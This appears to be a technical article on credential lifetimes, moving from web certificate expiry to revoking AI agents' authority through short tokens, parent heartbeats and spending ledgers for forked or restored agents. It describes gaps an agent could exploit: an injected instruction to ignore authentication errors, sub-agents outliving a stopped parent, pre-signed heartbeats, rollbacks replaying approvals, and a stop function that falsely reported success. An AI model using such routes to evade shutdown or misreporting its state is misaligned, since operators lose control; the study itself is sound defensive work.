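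When a browser connects to a website, the server sends its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The browser checks that an authority it trusts signed the certificate and that the certificate matches the site's address. It then compares the computer's clock with the certificate's start and end dates. If the time is outside that range, the browser shows a warning instead of the site. It can check the dates without an outside connection, and the website's owner can't switch the check off, because the browser runs on the visitor's computer.

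The end date matters most when someone steals the private key. A thief who has the key can pose as the website using a copy of the certificate, which works as well as the original and expires at the same moment. The owner can then get a new certificate by proving control of the address, for example by placing a file on the server, but the thief usually cannot.

### Revocation lists and online checks

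An authority can also revoke a certificate early, but browsers then need a way to learn that it was revoked. They can download a revocation list that the authority publishes, or use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to ask the authority about one certificate while the page loads. Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* (2025) reports that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, was receiving about 12 billion OCSP requests a day.

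If the authority doesn't answer, the browser has to either accept the certificate (fail open) or reject it (fail closed). Failing closed would make millions of websites unreachable whenever the authority's servers went down, so browsers that made the check generally failed open. But an attacker who can intercept a visitor's connection can often block the status request too. Feisty Duck concludes that browsers either skipped the check or ran it in a way that added no security.

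The check also revealed to the authority which website a visitor was opening. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason Let's Encrypt turned its service off on 6 August 2025. Let's Encrypt now publishes only lists of revoked certificates. Some browsers download condensed lists in advance, which avoids both the delay and the privacy problem. However, a list helps only if the authority has revoked the certificate.

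The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers, requires the authorities to revoke some certificates within 24 hours. Its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) acknowledges that revocation does not consistently happen on schedule, even when everyone knows which certificates are affected, but calls the enforcement of expiry dates "incredibly reliable".

### From 398 days to 47

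The ballot, which Apple proposed, cuts the maximum lifetime of a public web certificate from 398 days to 47 in three steps. Twenty-five certificate authorities voted for it in April 2025, five abstained and none opposed it. All four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) supported it. The table combines the Forum's timetable with Let's Encrypt's plans. The timetable comes from DigiCert, a company that sells certificates, and the plans come from Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025).

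| Date | Change | New lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2026 | Maximum for all authorities | 200 days |
| 10 February 2027 | Let's Encrypt default, now 90 days | 64 days |
| 15 March 2027 | Maximum for all authorities | 100 days |
| 16 February 2028 | Let's Encrypt default | 45 days |
| 15 March 2029 | Maximum for all authorities | 47 days |

The 200-day limit is in force as of October 2026. Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last 160 hours, a little over six days. These have been available to everyone since January 2026 (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*), but website owners have to opt in. Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default, because not every owner has automated renewal.

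Certificates can also outlast the facts they record. Suppose an authority checks that Alice controls a web address, and she sells it the next day. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC102* (2026) confirms that authorities may currently reuse such a check for 200 days. If Alice gets a new certificate on the last of those days, it can remain valid for another 200, so she could hold a working certificate for somebody else's address for almost 400 days. The limits for March 2029 are 10 days for the check and 47 for the certificate, which would reduce this to at most 57 days. The exposure window of a lease therefore depends on both the length of the lease and the age of the evidence at the last renewal.

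Shorter lifetimes leave less time to repair a failed renewal. Let's Encrypt recommends renewing after about two thirds of the lifetime, which leaves 30 days before a 90-day certificate expires, 15 days for a 45-day one and about 53 hours for a 160-hour one. Some owners use scripts that renew at a fixed interval instead. Renewing every 60 days works with a 90-day certificate, but with a 45-day one, visitors would see warnings for the last 15 days of each 60-day cycle. Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) therefore advises owners to search their scripts for numbers such as 60, 80 and 83.

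### The O2 and Firefox outages

On 6 December 2018, mobile data failed across the British operator O2's network. Ericsson, which supplied the equipment, traced the fault to an expired certificate in the software that manages customers' data connections. About 32 million people lost service, including customers of smaller companies that use O2's network, and 4G did not fully return until early the next morning. The same software failed that day at SoftBank in Japan, cutting off about 30 million customers for more than four hours.

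Backup equipment is little help against this kind of failure, because a spare machine running the same software with the same certificate stops at the same moment as the main one. Ericsson withdrew the faulty software versions, and SoftBank restored its service by returning to an older version. O2's compensation included two days' credit for customers on monthly contracts.

The Firefox accident began early on 4 May 2019 (UTC), when a certificate needed to verify add-on signatures expired. Firefox runs only add-ons signed by its developer, Mozilla, and it rechecked them about once a day, so over the following hours it disabled almost all of them, including ad blockers and password managers. There seems to be no exact count of the people affected, but Firefox had more than 200 million monthly users, and the fault could affect nearly any of them who used add-ons.

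Mozilla made a new certificate with the same name and key, so that the old signatures would be valid again, and began sending it out in less than 12 hours. The fastest way to deliver it was through a system for running experiments, which many users had switched off. Those users had to wait for new versions of Firefox, the first of which came out on 5 May.

Eric Rescorla, Firefox's chief technology officer at the time, later explained that the responsible team had known the expiry date but believed Firefox ignored such dates, because an earlier change had turned off the check for a different type of certificate in the same chain. Nobody had tested how Firefox would behave after the date. In its review, Mozilla called for better records of everything in Firefox that could expire, tests with the clock set forward, and an emergency update channel separate from the experiments.

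Expired certificates still cause outages. Help Net Security's *Certificate failures can cost firms over $250,000* (2026) describes a DigiCert survey in which 34% of companies had had an outage from an expired certificate. Nearly a quarter of respondents put the cost of their worst certificate incident above $250,000. DigiCert sells certificate management, so it has an interest in these figures. The survey also can't show how many outages shorter certificate lifetimes would add. Shorter lifetimes make forgotten manual renewals more likely to cause trouble, but they also push companies to automate renewal and give them more frequent practice at it.

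### Access tokens and workload certificates

AI agents often use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a user's account without learning the password. Once the user agrees, an issuer gives the program an access token with a limited scope, such as reading a calendar. As *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains, these are usually bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use. If someone forks an agent that holds one, the copy can use it too, and the calendar service cannot tell the two agents apart.

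A program's access token commonly lasts about an hour. The program may also hold a refresh token, which can last for days or months, and exchange it for new access tokens. Many services can check a signed access token without contacting the issuer. The arrangement is a lease, because the issuer can refuse the next exchange and the program's access then ends once its current token expires. However, a copy of the program that has the refresh token can renew its own access. Some issuers therefore replace the refresh token at each use. If an old one is used again, two programs may hold copies of it, and the issuer can cancel access for both.

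Workload certificates identify running programs inside a company's systems, much as web certificates identify websites, and ordinary software renews them automatically. By default, they last one hour in SPIRE, an open-source system that issues them, and 24 hours in Istio, which manages connections between programs.

Cancelling an agent's permission early runs into much the same problem as revoking a web certificate. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) sent a cancellation to two receivers, each of which had to pass it on to four gateways that checked an agent's tool calls. They then cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways. Both receivers stored the cancellation and confirmed it to the sender, but the four cut-off gateways still admitted every test call assigned to them, 112 of the 225 in total. That share results from the design of the test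 and is not an estimate of how often this happens. If the permission had also carried an end date, those gateways could have refused it after that date without receiving any message.

An agent can use a token to create something that keeps working after the token expires. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) gives the examples of a second token and a job that continues after the first token is gone. Suppose an agent with a one-hour token schedules a nightly export of customer data. If the scheduler runs the export under its own credentials, the export will continue every night after the agent's token has expired. The job needs an end date too, and the issuer has to know that the job exists.

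### Counting actions instead of seconds

An hour, or even a minute, is a long time for a program that acts quickly. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, puts the number of unauthorised actions that a time-limited credential can permit at

v × T,

where v is the number of actions per unit of time and T is the credential's lifetime. A person who makes one request a second could make 60 in a 60-second window. An agent making 100 calls a second could make 6,000, and a system making 10,000 a second could make 600,000.

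Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, simulated four ways of cutting off an agent's access while it updated sales records at 100 calls per tick, the simulation's unit of time. When the issuer cancelled the credential at the start, a credential that expired after 60 ticks still allowed 6,000 calls. Checking with the issuer at intervals allowed 2,400, and sending out a cancellation that took five ticks to arrive allowed 500. A credential valid for only 50 calls allowed 50.

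The simulated agent works at a constant speed, so these results match Parakhin's formulas exactly. They illustrate the arithmetic and are not evidence about real agents. A single agent that waits for a language model before each call will usually make far fewer than 100 calls a second, but it could reach that rate by writing and running a script or by starting many sub-agents.

A limit on calls does not help much if agents are slow. In Parakhin's banking simulation, ten agents each acted on about half the ticks. Credentials limited to 60 calls let through 32.3 unauthorised actions on average, slightly more than the 29.9 for credentials that expired after 120 ticks. Using both limits is safer. If a credential ends after n calls or T seconds, whichever comes first, the number of unauthorised calls is at most

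min(n, v × T).

With limits of n = 50 calls and T = 60 seconds, an agent making 100 calls a second has to renew after half a second, while one making a call every ten seconds can make about six calls before the time limit stops it.

The service that receives the calls, or a gateway in front of it, should keep the count. In Parakhin's simulation, the agent keeps its own count and asks for renewal when the count reaches zero. A dishonest agent could ignore the count, and forking the agent would duplicate it. Parakhin also notes that an attacker could use the 50 calls for the most damaging actions available, and that an agent remembers what it has read after its credential ends.

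### Consent that outlasts its context

Limits measured in seconds or calls don't correspond to the length of a task. If an agent with a one-hour token finishes a job in four minutes, it keeps its authority for another 56 minutes without needing it. If the job takes three hours, the token expires partway through. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes both problems. Renewing the token can prevent the second, but it makes the first worse if the issuer doesn't know whether the task is still under way.

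A user's approval can last much longer than an access token. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how eight coding agents in everyday use store a user's permission to run a command or tool. Four (Codex, Gemini CLI, Goose and OpenCode) can save it as a rule that allows later actions without asking again. If a Gemini CLI user permanently approves a command that changes one file's access settings, the saved rule also covers that command for other files. Codex saves the beginning of the approved command, but not the task, the project or the reason for the approval.

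Zhang and colleagues tested how quickly such permissions accumulate. They took actions that would normally need approval and measured what share the agents would allow after a history of harmless tasks. Goose, which saves only the name of the tool, allowed all of them after one task. Gemini CLI allowed 12% after one task and 84% after 64. Codex and OpenCode, which save more of the command, allowed 12% and 11% after 64 tasks.

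The researchers then tested how an attacker could use the saved permissions. In 55 cases with Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose, the approved action stayed the same, but something it depended on, such as a file or program, had changed. Saved permissions raised the attacks' success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points. The researchers had chosen the earlier tasks to produce useful permissions, so the result measures what a patient attacker could achieve. Ordinary use would probably be less risky.

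In a separate experiment with 508 attacks on simulated office and banking tasks, the earlier tasks were not chosen to suit the attack. Once permissions from 64 tasks had been saved by tool name, the attack success rate rose from zero to 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 27.9% for GPT-4.1, but stayed at zero for Claude Sonnet 5, which almost never attempted the harmful action. The increases occurred because the software around the models stopped asking the user for approval, not because the models became more willing to do harm as permissions accumulated.

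More precise permissions reduced the problem. When a saved approval covered only the same operation on the same file, account or recipient, success rates for the four models that had been clearly vulnerable fell to between 1.2% and 3.9%. When permissions applied only to the current task, the rate was zero for all six models. The zero rate is partly a result of the test's design, because none of the harmful actions belonged to the user's current task.

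An expiry date on each saved rule would help only to a limited extent. One task was enough to open everything in Goose, so a rule that lasted 24 hours would still allow whatever the agent did for the rest of the day. Expiry would, however, stop permissions from piling up over months without the user having to remember to delete them.

### The price of shorter lifetimes

If a person has to approve every renewal, an eight-hour job needs eight approvals with one-hour permissions and 96 with five-minute ones. Surapani and colleagues warn that frequent requests tire people out and lead them to grant broad permissions that the agent remembers, which are the kind of rules Zhang and colleagues found. A time limit that is too short can therefore leave an agent with more lasting authority than a longer limit would.

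Website owners don't have to approve each certificate renewal, because software can prove that they control the web address. Software can also check whether an agent's task is still running and whether its owner has cancelled it, but it can't decide whether the owner would still agree to an action after circumstances change. It seems best for the user to approve a task once, with named files or accounts and an end date, and for the agent to then receive short-lived tokens automatically until the task ends. Anything outside the approved task would need the user's approval. Users who repeat similar tasks will still see more approval requests than with saved rules, but far fewer than if they had to approve every token.

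Automatic renewal still depends on the issuer's server. If the server fails, staggered expiry times keep the agents from all stopping at once. Machines that share a single expiry date, whether in O2's network or under licences for AI chips, lack that protection. Even with staggered times, a token may expire after an agent has withdrawn money from one account but before it has deposited it in another. The agent's software should check that the token has enough time and calls left before starting a step that is unsafe to leave half finished. The service should also treat the withdrawal and deposit as one transaction, so that a lapse between them cancels both.

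## Sub-agents that lose access when their parent stops

A token usually expires at a set time, whether or not the agent that passed it on is still running. Suppose a coding assistant starts 50 sub-agents to repair a company's software and gives each a token that lasts an hour. Ten minutes later, the operator notices that the assistant is planning insecure changes and shuts it down. The sub-agents already have their instructions and tokens, so they can keep changing the software for another 50 minutes. Deochake (2026) uses a similar case in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* to argue that a sub-agent's access should depend on regular messages from its parent.

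In this design, the parent sends its sub-agents (its "children") a signed heartbeat every ten seconds or so. A child must present a recent heartbeat whenever it uses a service, such as a code repository. If the parent stops, the heartbeats stop too, and after about 40 seconds the service refuses the children's requests. The operator can therefore cut off the children's access by stopping the parent, without having to find them.

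### Keys and signatures

The owner of a digital signature signs messages with a secret private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. A service that stores a parent's public key can therefore recognise that parent's heartbeats but cannot forge them.

A key derivation function takes a secret key and a label, such as a sub-agent's name, and returns another secret key. The same inputs always give the same result, but nobody can feasibly work out the original key from the new one.

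Each agent in Deochake's scheme has an identity key pair for signing its requests. It uses its private identity key to derive a second key pair, which it uses to sign heartbeats, and a secret, from which it derives its children's identity keys. A parent can therefore create a thousand children without requesting keys from a central server. An agent can compute the keys of every agent below it but not those of its parent.

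The parent also gives each child a credential containing the child's name, the child's public key, and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the parent's public heartbeat key and the child's name. The hash ties the child to one parent.

### The three algorithms

The first algorithm runs on the parent. It divides time into numbered intervals of, for example, ten seconds. In each interval, the parent hashes its public heartbeat key together with the interval's number, signs the hash and sends it out. The message is 168 bytes long and is the same for every child.

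The second algorithm runs on the child. When the child contacts a service, the service sends it a random number. The child signs this number together with the heartbeat's interval number and signature, then sends it all back to the service with its credential. An eavesdropper can't reuse the reply later, because the service will send a different random number.

The third algorithm runs on the service, which is the enforcement point. It accepts the request only if

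1. the heartbeat is no older than the maximum age;
2. the parent's signature on the heartbeat is valid;
3. the hash in the credential matches this parent and this child;
4. the child's signature is valid.

The service needs only the parent's stored public key and its own clock, so it can make these checks while cut off from every other machine.

The printed algorithm omits two necessary checks. Anyone can compute the hash from public information, so the service must also check that a trusted issuer signed the credential. In Deochake's version for OAuth, the ordinary token check does this. The algorithm also rejects heartbeats that are too old but not ones dated in the future. A parent can announce a shutdown by sending a heartbeat with the interval number 2⁶⁴ − 1, and under the algorithm as printed, a child could use that announcement as a heartbeat that never gets too old. Deochake's tests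 did reject future heartbeats, so the program probably contains the missing comparison.

A parent can also cut off a single child by no longer sending it heartbeats. But every child receives the same heartbeat, so a sibling could forward it to the child that was cut off. In one of the delivery methods Deochake describes, agents routinely forward heartbeats to each other. To cut off one child reliably, the parent would have to sign a separate heartbeat for each child, or the service would need a list of cancelled children.

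### The 41-second window

Suppose the interval is 10 seconds and the maximum age is 30 seconds. The parent signs a heartbeat at 12:00:00 and immediately stops. The service counts age in whole intervals and accepts ages from zero to three. The heartbeat reaches age three at 12:00:30 and age four at 12:00:40, when the service begins to refuse it. If the service's clock is one second slow, refusals begin at 12:00:41.

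With a maximum age W, an interval h and a clock error of up to e,

exposure window ≤ W + h + e = 30 + 10 + 1 = 41 seconds.

If the parent stops at 12:00:09 instead, its last heartbeat is the same, so the children have only 31 or 32 seconds left. With accurate clocks, the children keep access for 30 to 40 seconds after the parent stops, depending on when in the heartbeat interval it stops.

This is the general lease formula with T equal to 40 seconds, but it doesn't allow for actions already under way, such as an export that begins in the fortieth second and still runs to its end. Deochake also points out that the window starts only when the operator stops the parent. If the operator takes 20 minutes to notice a problem, the total exposure is nearly 21 minutes.

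Deochake claims a 90-fold improvement over OAuth (3,600 seconds divided by 40). The improvement is 7.5-fold over certificates that last five minutes, and there is no improvement over tokens that last 40 seconds. A service can also check a signed token's expiry time without a network connection, so heartbeats have no advantage for offline checks.

Tying sub-agents' access to a heartbeat from their parent reduces the signing needed for renewal. If 1,000 sub-agents renewed ordinary tokens every ten seconds, a central issuer would have to sign 100 tokens a second, whereas the parent signs one heartbeat every ten seconds for all of them. Access also ends when the parent stops, even if the token issuer is not notified.

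### Tests with running agents

Deochake, of the security company SentinelOne, tested the scheme with agents built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Five workers were making tool calls continuously when Deochake killed their parent. With one-hour tokens, they made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds before the test ended. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in the first 11.9 seconds and none after that.

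The heartbeat settings in this test limited the window to 20 seconds, half of what Deochake recommends for general use. Both groups made about four calls a second, so the recommended settings could have allowed about 160 calls, almost as many as the 175 under ordinary tokens. Most of the difference would have come after the test, when the one-hour tokens still had 3,555 seconds left, enough for about 14,000 more calls.

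In another test, a worker received an injected instruction to ignore authentication errors and keep making tool calls. When the only defence was guardrails (software that screens what goes into and comes out of a model), the worker made 20 calls after it should have stopped. With heartbeats, the model still followed the instruction and tried ten more calls, but all ten failed. The test is small, but the result is unsurprising because the model plays no part in the check. A more capable model would get the same refusals unless it found a usable key or a tool without the check.

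Deochake also copied a child's key and heartbeat to simulate a theft. The thief and the real child both had access while the parent ran, and both lost it 13.2 seconds after the parent stopped. Deochake compares this with the hour that a stolen one-hour token would last. However, heartbeats are not secret, and if nobody notices the theft, a thief who keeps receiving them keeps access for as long as the parent runs, even if that is a week.

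The scheme added only 0.71% to the time agents needed for five software tasks, and each check took about 0.2 milliseconds whether there were ten children or 10,000. All the tests ran on Deochake's own machine, some with artificial network delays.

### Lost heartbeats and slow clocks

A short window makes it more likely that working agents will lose access by mistake. Deochake simulated 100 children over 100 intervals on a network that randomly lost some heartbeats. With a maximum age of 30 seconds and 10% of heartbeats lost, the rate of false refusals was 0.15%. Deochake attributes this low rate to the fact that the service should refuse a child only after it misses four heartbeats in a row. But the chance of that is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, so the simulated rate was 15 times as high as this explanation predicts.

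The likely reason is that new children start without a heartbeat, so the service refuses any child that misses its first one. At 10% loss, one would expect about 11 refusals among the 100 children in the first three intervals and only about one in the other 97. The same calculation comes close to Deochake's results at every loss rate:

| Heartbeats lost | Chance of missing four in a row | Expected refusals if children start without a heartbeat | Deochake's simulation |
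|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.000001% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.0006% | 0.05% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.12% | 0.15% |
| 20% | 0.16% | 0.40% | 0.39% |
| 30% | 0.81% | 1.20% | 1.24% |

If this explanation is right, a parent could prevent most false refusals at ordinary loss rates by giving each child a heartbeat when creating it.

An interruption that affects every child at once is more worrying than the random loss of heartbeats. If the parent's connection fails for 40 seconds, or its computer takes that long to restart, the service refuses all its children, even those that are working properly. A second delivery route helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the first. When agents forward heartbeats to one another, some agents can also be left out. In a simulation where each agent forwarded heartbeats to three random others, about 11% of agents had no route from the parent, and the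 service refused 10.8% of requests even when the network lost few messages. The service refused no requests when each agent forwarded heartbeats to five others.

A parent can also sign heartbeats in advance. Signing enough for three extra intervals reduced false refusals to 0.01% at 10% loss. But the children can use these heartbeats after the parent stops, which lengthens the window from 41 seconds to 71. Deochake maintains that this is no less safe, because the parent can change its heartbeat key, but an offline service would not learn of the change.

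Clock errors can also lengthen the window. Deochake measured a window of 70 seconds when the service's clock was 30 seconds slow. If the clock is more than 30 seconds fast, even new heartbeats look too old and the service refuses all requests. Computers that synchronise their clocks over a network usually agree to within a tenth of a second, according to Deochake, so large errors are mainly a risk on isolated machines or where an attacker can change the clock.

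### Agents in the middle of the tree

Sub-agents can have their own sub-agents. In a three-level test with a stated bound of 8 seconds, the service refused the third-level agent only after 8.16 seconds. Deochake counts this as a pass, although the bound is supposed to be strict. The extra 0.16 seconds may just be the gap between two test requests.

A larger test had 49 agents: a root agent, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After Deochake killed the root, the other 48 lost access within the 20-second bound. The slowest coordinator and the slowest worker each took 16.0 seconds, and the slowest sub-worker took 15.4.

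The printed algorithm cannot produce this result by itself, because it checks only the immediate parent's heartbeat. If the root stops and a coordinator keeps signing, the coordinator loses its own access, but its workers still have fresh heartbeats, so the service accepts the workers indefinitely.

Coordinators could stop signing when the root's heartbeats become too old, but the delays would add up at each level. With the 41-second window, workers could keep access for 82 seconds after the root stopped, and sub-workers for 123. A coordinator under an attacker's control could also keep signing.

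A safer service would require a fresh heartbeat from every agent above the one making the request. All levels would then lapse at about the same time, as they did in the 49-agent test. Deochake also says the number of signatures to check grows with the depth of the tree, so the tested program probably works this way. A better test would include a coordinator that deliberately keeps signing after the root stops.

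*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar gap in agents that replace or fork themselves. If someone cancels an agent's permission while one of its descendants is offline, a grandchild may still be able to use a stored permission later. Zhu and Wang close the gap by checking every protected action against a central record of the whole family, but services can then no longer decide whether to allow an action without a connection to that record.

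A sub-agent can also have two parents, as when two supervisors share a research agent. *VERA* (2026), a proposal for cancelling delegated permissions, requires such an agent to stay active as long as either parent still authorises it. Deochake's hash ties a credential to one parent, so the research agent would need a credential from each. It could then use the second supervisor's credential to finish a job that the first had cancelled. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* also raises this danger. To prevent it, the service would have to track which supervisor each job belongs to.

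### Stolen keys and heartbeats signed in advance

A thief with a parent's private heartbeat key can sign heartbeats indefinitely. Deochake accepts that the scheme can't stop this offline, because someone has to tell every service to reject the old public key. The design therefore assumes the heartbeat key is kept in secure hardware that can sign messages but does not export the key. The identity key needs the same protection, because anyone who has it can derive the heartbeat key.

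Deochake argues that misusing a key in such hardware would require a physical attack or one that exploits signals such as timing or power use. This seems too optimistic, because an attacker who controls the parent's software may be able to request signatures without extracting the key. The first algorithm takes the current time as an input, so if the software supplies that time, the attacker can request heartbeats for later intervals. Signing a day's supply of 8,640 heartbeats would take about half a second at the speed Deochake measured on an Apple computer, though secure hardware is often slower. The children could then keep their access for a day after the operator killed the parent. To prevent this, the hardware needs its own clock and must not sign heartbeats for times far ahead.

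It would help if the operator's software, rather than the parent agent, signed the heartbeats. Like a watchdog timer, a heartbeat from the agent doesn't show that the operator still wants the agent to run. In Deochake's integration, the parent runs the heartbeat loop, so the operator has to stop the parent to end its children's access.

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested the stop functions of several coding agents. Claude Code's function reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. If such a process were sending heartbeats, its sub-agents would keep their access while the operator believed the parent had stopped.

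### Actions that no service checks

Like an agent cut off by Khan's gate, a sub-agent that loses access keeps running and can still call its model, unless the provider also checks heartbeats. In tests, Deochake put the check around every tool call, including shell commands. But no outside service can refuse a command that runs on the sub-agent's own machine, so a sub-agent that finds another way to run commands can avoid the check.

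A service may also have accepted work before the lapse. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* tested actions that an agent had scheduled before someone withdrew its authority. The actions went ahead in all three runs that only cancelled the task or withdrew the permission at its source. An additional block at the point where the action would take effect stopped them in all four runs that used one. A service that checks the heartbeat when an agent schedules an action therefore has to check it again before carrying the action out.

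Adding the heartbeat check to only some services could make matters worse. Deochake suggests giving OAuth tokens a long lifetime, such as 24 hours, because the heartbeats control access. But services normally ignore token fields they don't recognise, so a service without the heartbeat check would accept the token for the whole 24 hours. If a company switched from one-hour tokens and missed one service, the exposure window there would grow from one hour to 24.

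### End dates for delegated permissions

Sub-agents can inherit an end date for their permissions as well as a deadline for their running time. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) requires every delegated permission to have a finite lifetime no longer than its parent's. If an agent needs more time, a controller must renew its permission at intervals, and each renewal leaves a record.

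Tallam writes the rule as

child's lifetime ≤ parent's lifetime,

and defines a lifetime as a duration that starts when the agent receives the permission. Taken alone, this would not achieve the aim. If a parent receives a 60-minute permission at 12:00 and delegates it for 60 minutes at 12:50, the two lifetimes are equal, but the child's permission ends at 13:50 and the parent's at 13:00. The rule should compare end dates:

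child's start + child's lifetime ≤ parent's start + parent's lifetime.

Tallam's procedure for checking permissions instead removes expired permissions from every agent in the chain, then allows only those that all the agents still hold. When the parent's permission expires at 13:00, the child can no longer use its own. This works only if the service can check the whole chain, not just the child's token. Tallam supports the design with structural arguments but no formal proof.

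Some draft internet standards contain similar rules. Hassan's *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (2026) proposes a chain in which no link may expire later than the one before it. A service must check every link and reject the whole chain if any link breaks this rule. Another draft, the IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), limits a child's expiry date in the same way so that a service can check it offline.

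*L3M* (2026), a proposed system for running agents, also makes parent agents share their computing budgets with their children. When the system retires an agent, it retires every agent below it.

End dates and heartbeats protect against different failures. When a parent crashes, its heartbeats stop and its children lose access, even if its one-hour permission has just begun. A thief who has the parent's heartbeat key can keep sending heartbeats, but the children still lose access when the hour ends, provided the thief can't also renew the permission. Tokens used with heartbeats should therefore last about an hour instead of the 24 hours Deochake suggests, even though the agents would then have to renew them every hour.

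## Agents that are forked or restored from backup

An end date limits how long an agent and its copies can act, but not how much they can do in that time. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that may spend 100 units. It produces two modified versions of itself, and the company compares each one with the original permission. Neither version requests more than the original had, so each gets a limit of 100 units, and together they can spend 200.

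Forking can also let an agent get around a restriction. Suppose an agent may read customer records and may email outside addresses, but may not email the records to outsiders. After a fork, one copy keeps the right to read and the other keeps the right to email. If the first passes the records to the second, the second can email them to outsiders, even though each copy stays within its own permissions.

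Some coding agents already give sub-agents full copies of their permissions. *AuthorityLens* (2026) measures which test outcomes each agent in a system can bring about alone. Codex's sub-agents inherit the main agent's permissions and can do everything it can. In one OpenCode configuration, even the sub-agent for exploring code could bring about all 537 outcomes available to the main agent. Gemini's help agent, by contrast, could bring about none. These figures cover kinds of action, not spending, but if a spending limit applied to each agent separately, every new sub-agent would raise the total that could be spent.

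### Restored agents and used approvals

Restoring an agent from a backup can revive a permission it has already used. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested this with Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, and simulated outside services. After the agent made a bank transfer, the researchers restored it to a point before the transfer. The bank recognised repeated payments by their reference number, but the restored agent made up a new number, so the bank accepted the second transfer as a new payment. All ten restored runs paid twice, compared with none of the ten runs without a restoration.

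The researchers also tested a single-use approval. A manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a signed token and deletes the data. An employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. When the service checked only the token's signature, the second deletion succeeded in both attempts. When the service kept a list of used tokens, it refused the second deletion every time. Two attempts are few, but the result is unsurprising because using a token does not change its signature. An end date would have helped only if the token had expired before the employee rewound the agent.

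### A ledger for every version of an agent

Zhu and Wang propose keeping the count in an external ledger that neither the agent nor its copies can edit. The ledger records every version of the agent, which they call a generation, and each one's remaining allowance. The enforcement point checks every protected action against the ledger and deducts the amount the action uses in the same step.

The ledger gives each generation a unique number. The generation's identity is a hash of this number, its ancestry and a description of its software, so two generations with identical code have different identities. If someone copies a running agent without registering the copy, both programs present the same identity. The ledger may be unable to distinguish them, but they share one balance, so together they can still spend only 100 units.

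When an agent forks, the ledger divides its remaining budget:

sum of the children's budgets ≤ parent's budget − parent's spending.

The ledger deactivates the parent and activates the children in a single transaction. If a company instead activated a new version and then switched off the old one, a crash between the two steps could leave both active.

*Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) protects a task budget with a fixed pool of identities. If the coordinating agent starts more sub-agents than the budget allows, the pool runs out and the extra sub-agents get no task. *Agent libOS* (2026) reserves a fork's budget against its current parent's budget. It also removes revoked, expired and limited-use permissions from the fork, so the fork can't inherit a single-use approval.

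Zhu and Wang's ledger revokes an agent by adding its identifier to a permanent list. Every generation's record includes the identifiers of all its ancestors, and the enforcement point refuses any generation with an ancestor on the list, so nobody has to find the descendants. A descendant that has been offline for a week can keep running, but the enforcement point will refuse its next protected action.

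A restored version counts as a new generation, even if its code is identical to an earlier one's. It gets a new number and can receive only what the version it replaces has left of the grant. The owner can also issue a new grant, but only when no generation under the old one is active. Someone outside the agent's control has to approve each new generation, or an agent could approve its own successor through a second account.

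### The 100 units after a fork and a rollback

Suppose agent A is allowed to spend up to 100 units on flights and hotels. It spends 20 and then forks into B, which gets 50 units for flights, and C, which gets 30 for hotels. B spends 15 and C spends 10. The operator then finds a fault in B and replaces it with D, a restored copy of A's original software.

| Event | A | B | C | D | Total spent | Still available |
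|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A receives the grant | 100 | – | – | – | 0 | 100 |
| A spends 20 | 80 | – | – | – | 20 | 80 |
| A forks | inactive | 50 | 30 | – | 20 | 80 |
| B spends 15 and C spends 10 | inactive | 35 | 20 | – | 45 | 55 |
| D replaces B | inactive | inactive | 20 | 35 | 45 | 55 |
| The operator revokes B | inactive | revoked | 20 | revoked | 45 | 20 |

If the backup had included A's own counter, D would have started with 100 units. Under the ledger, D gets at most 35 units, which it can use only for flights because B had no permission to book hotels. Revoking B also stops D, its descendant, but not C. Revoking A would stop both C and D. After B's revocation, D's 35 units are lost unless the owner makes a new grant, since C can't take over a budget from another branch.

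The children have different tasks because the program Zhu and Wang tested never lets two active generations hold the same permission. Their general model does let generations share a permission, but it also counts and limits the agents holding each one.

The ledger limits total spending but does not always prevent a repeated payment. If an agent sends the same request twice with the same reference number, the ledger returns the first receipt and deducts nothing more. But a restored agent may make up a new number, as in the bank test. If D has enough money left, it can pay for the same flight again.

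Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, propose recording which requests refer to the same action. In their example, a school approves the purchase of one laptop, and its agent authorises payment to one supplier. If the agent then returns to an earlier point, its request for approval leads back to the approval it already has, and it can't pay a second supplier. They prove that a record of every request and approval is not enough to prevent a second payment unless it includes the links between them. However, each request must match a step in a registered workflow, which could be difficult for an agent that plans its steps as it goes.

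### Tests of the ledger

Zhu and Wang wrote 32 test cases and decided in advance that 14 should be allowed and 18 refused. Most concerned changes to an agent's software, and eight concerned events such as forks, revocations and rollbacks. They ran every case through two interfaces, one that called the ledger directly and one that sent it messages, and all 64 decisions were correct.

In 16 crash tests, the program was killed at different points while it was replacing one version of an agent with another. After the restart, the old version was active in 12 tests and the new version in the other 4. The two were never active at the same time. In another 32 tests, two successors tried to replace the same agent, and only one succeeded each time.

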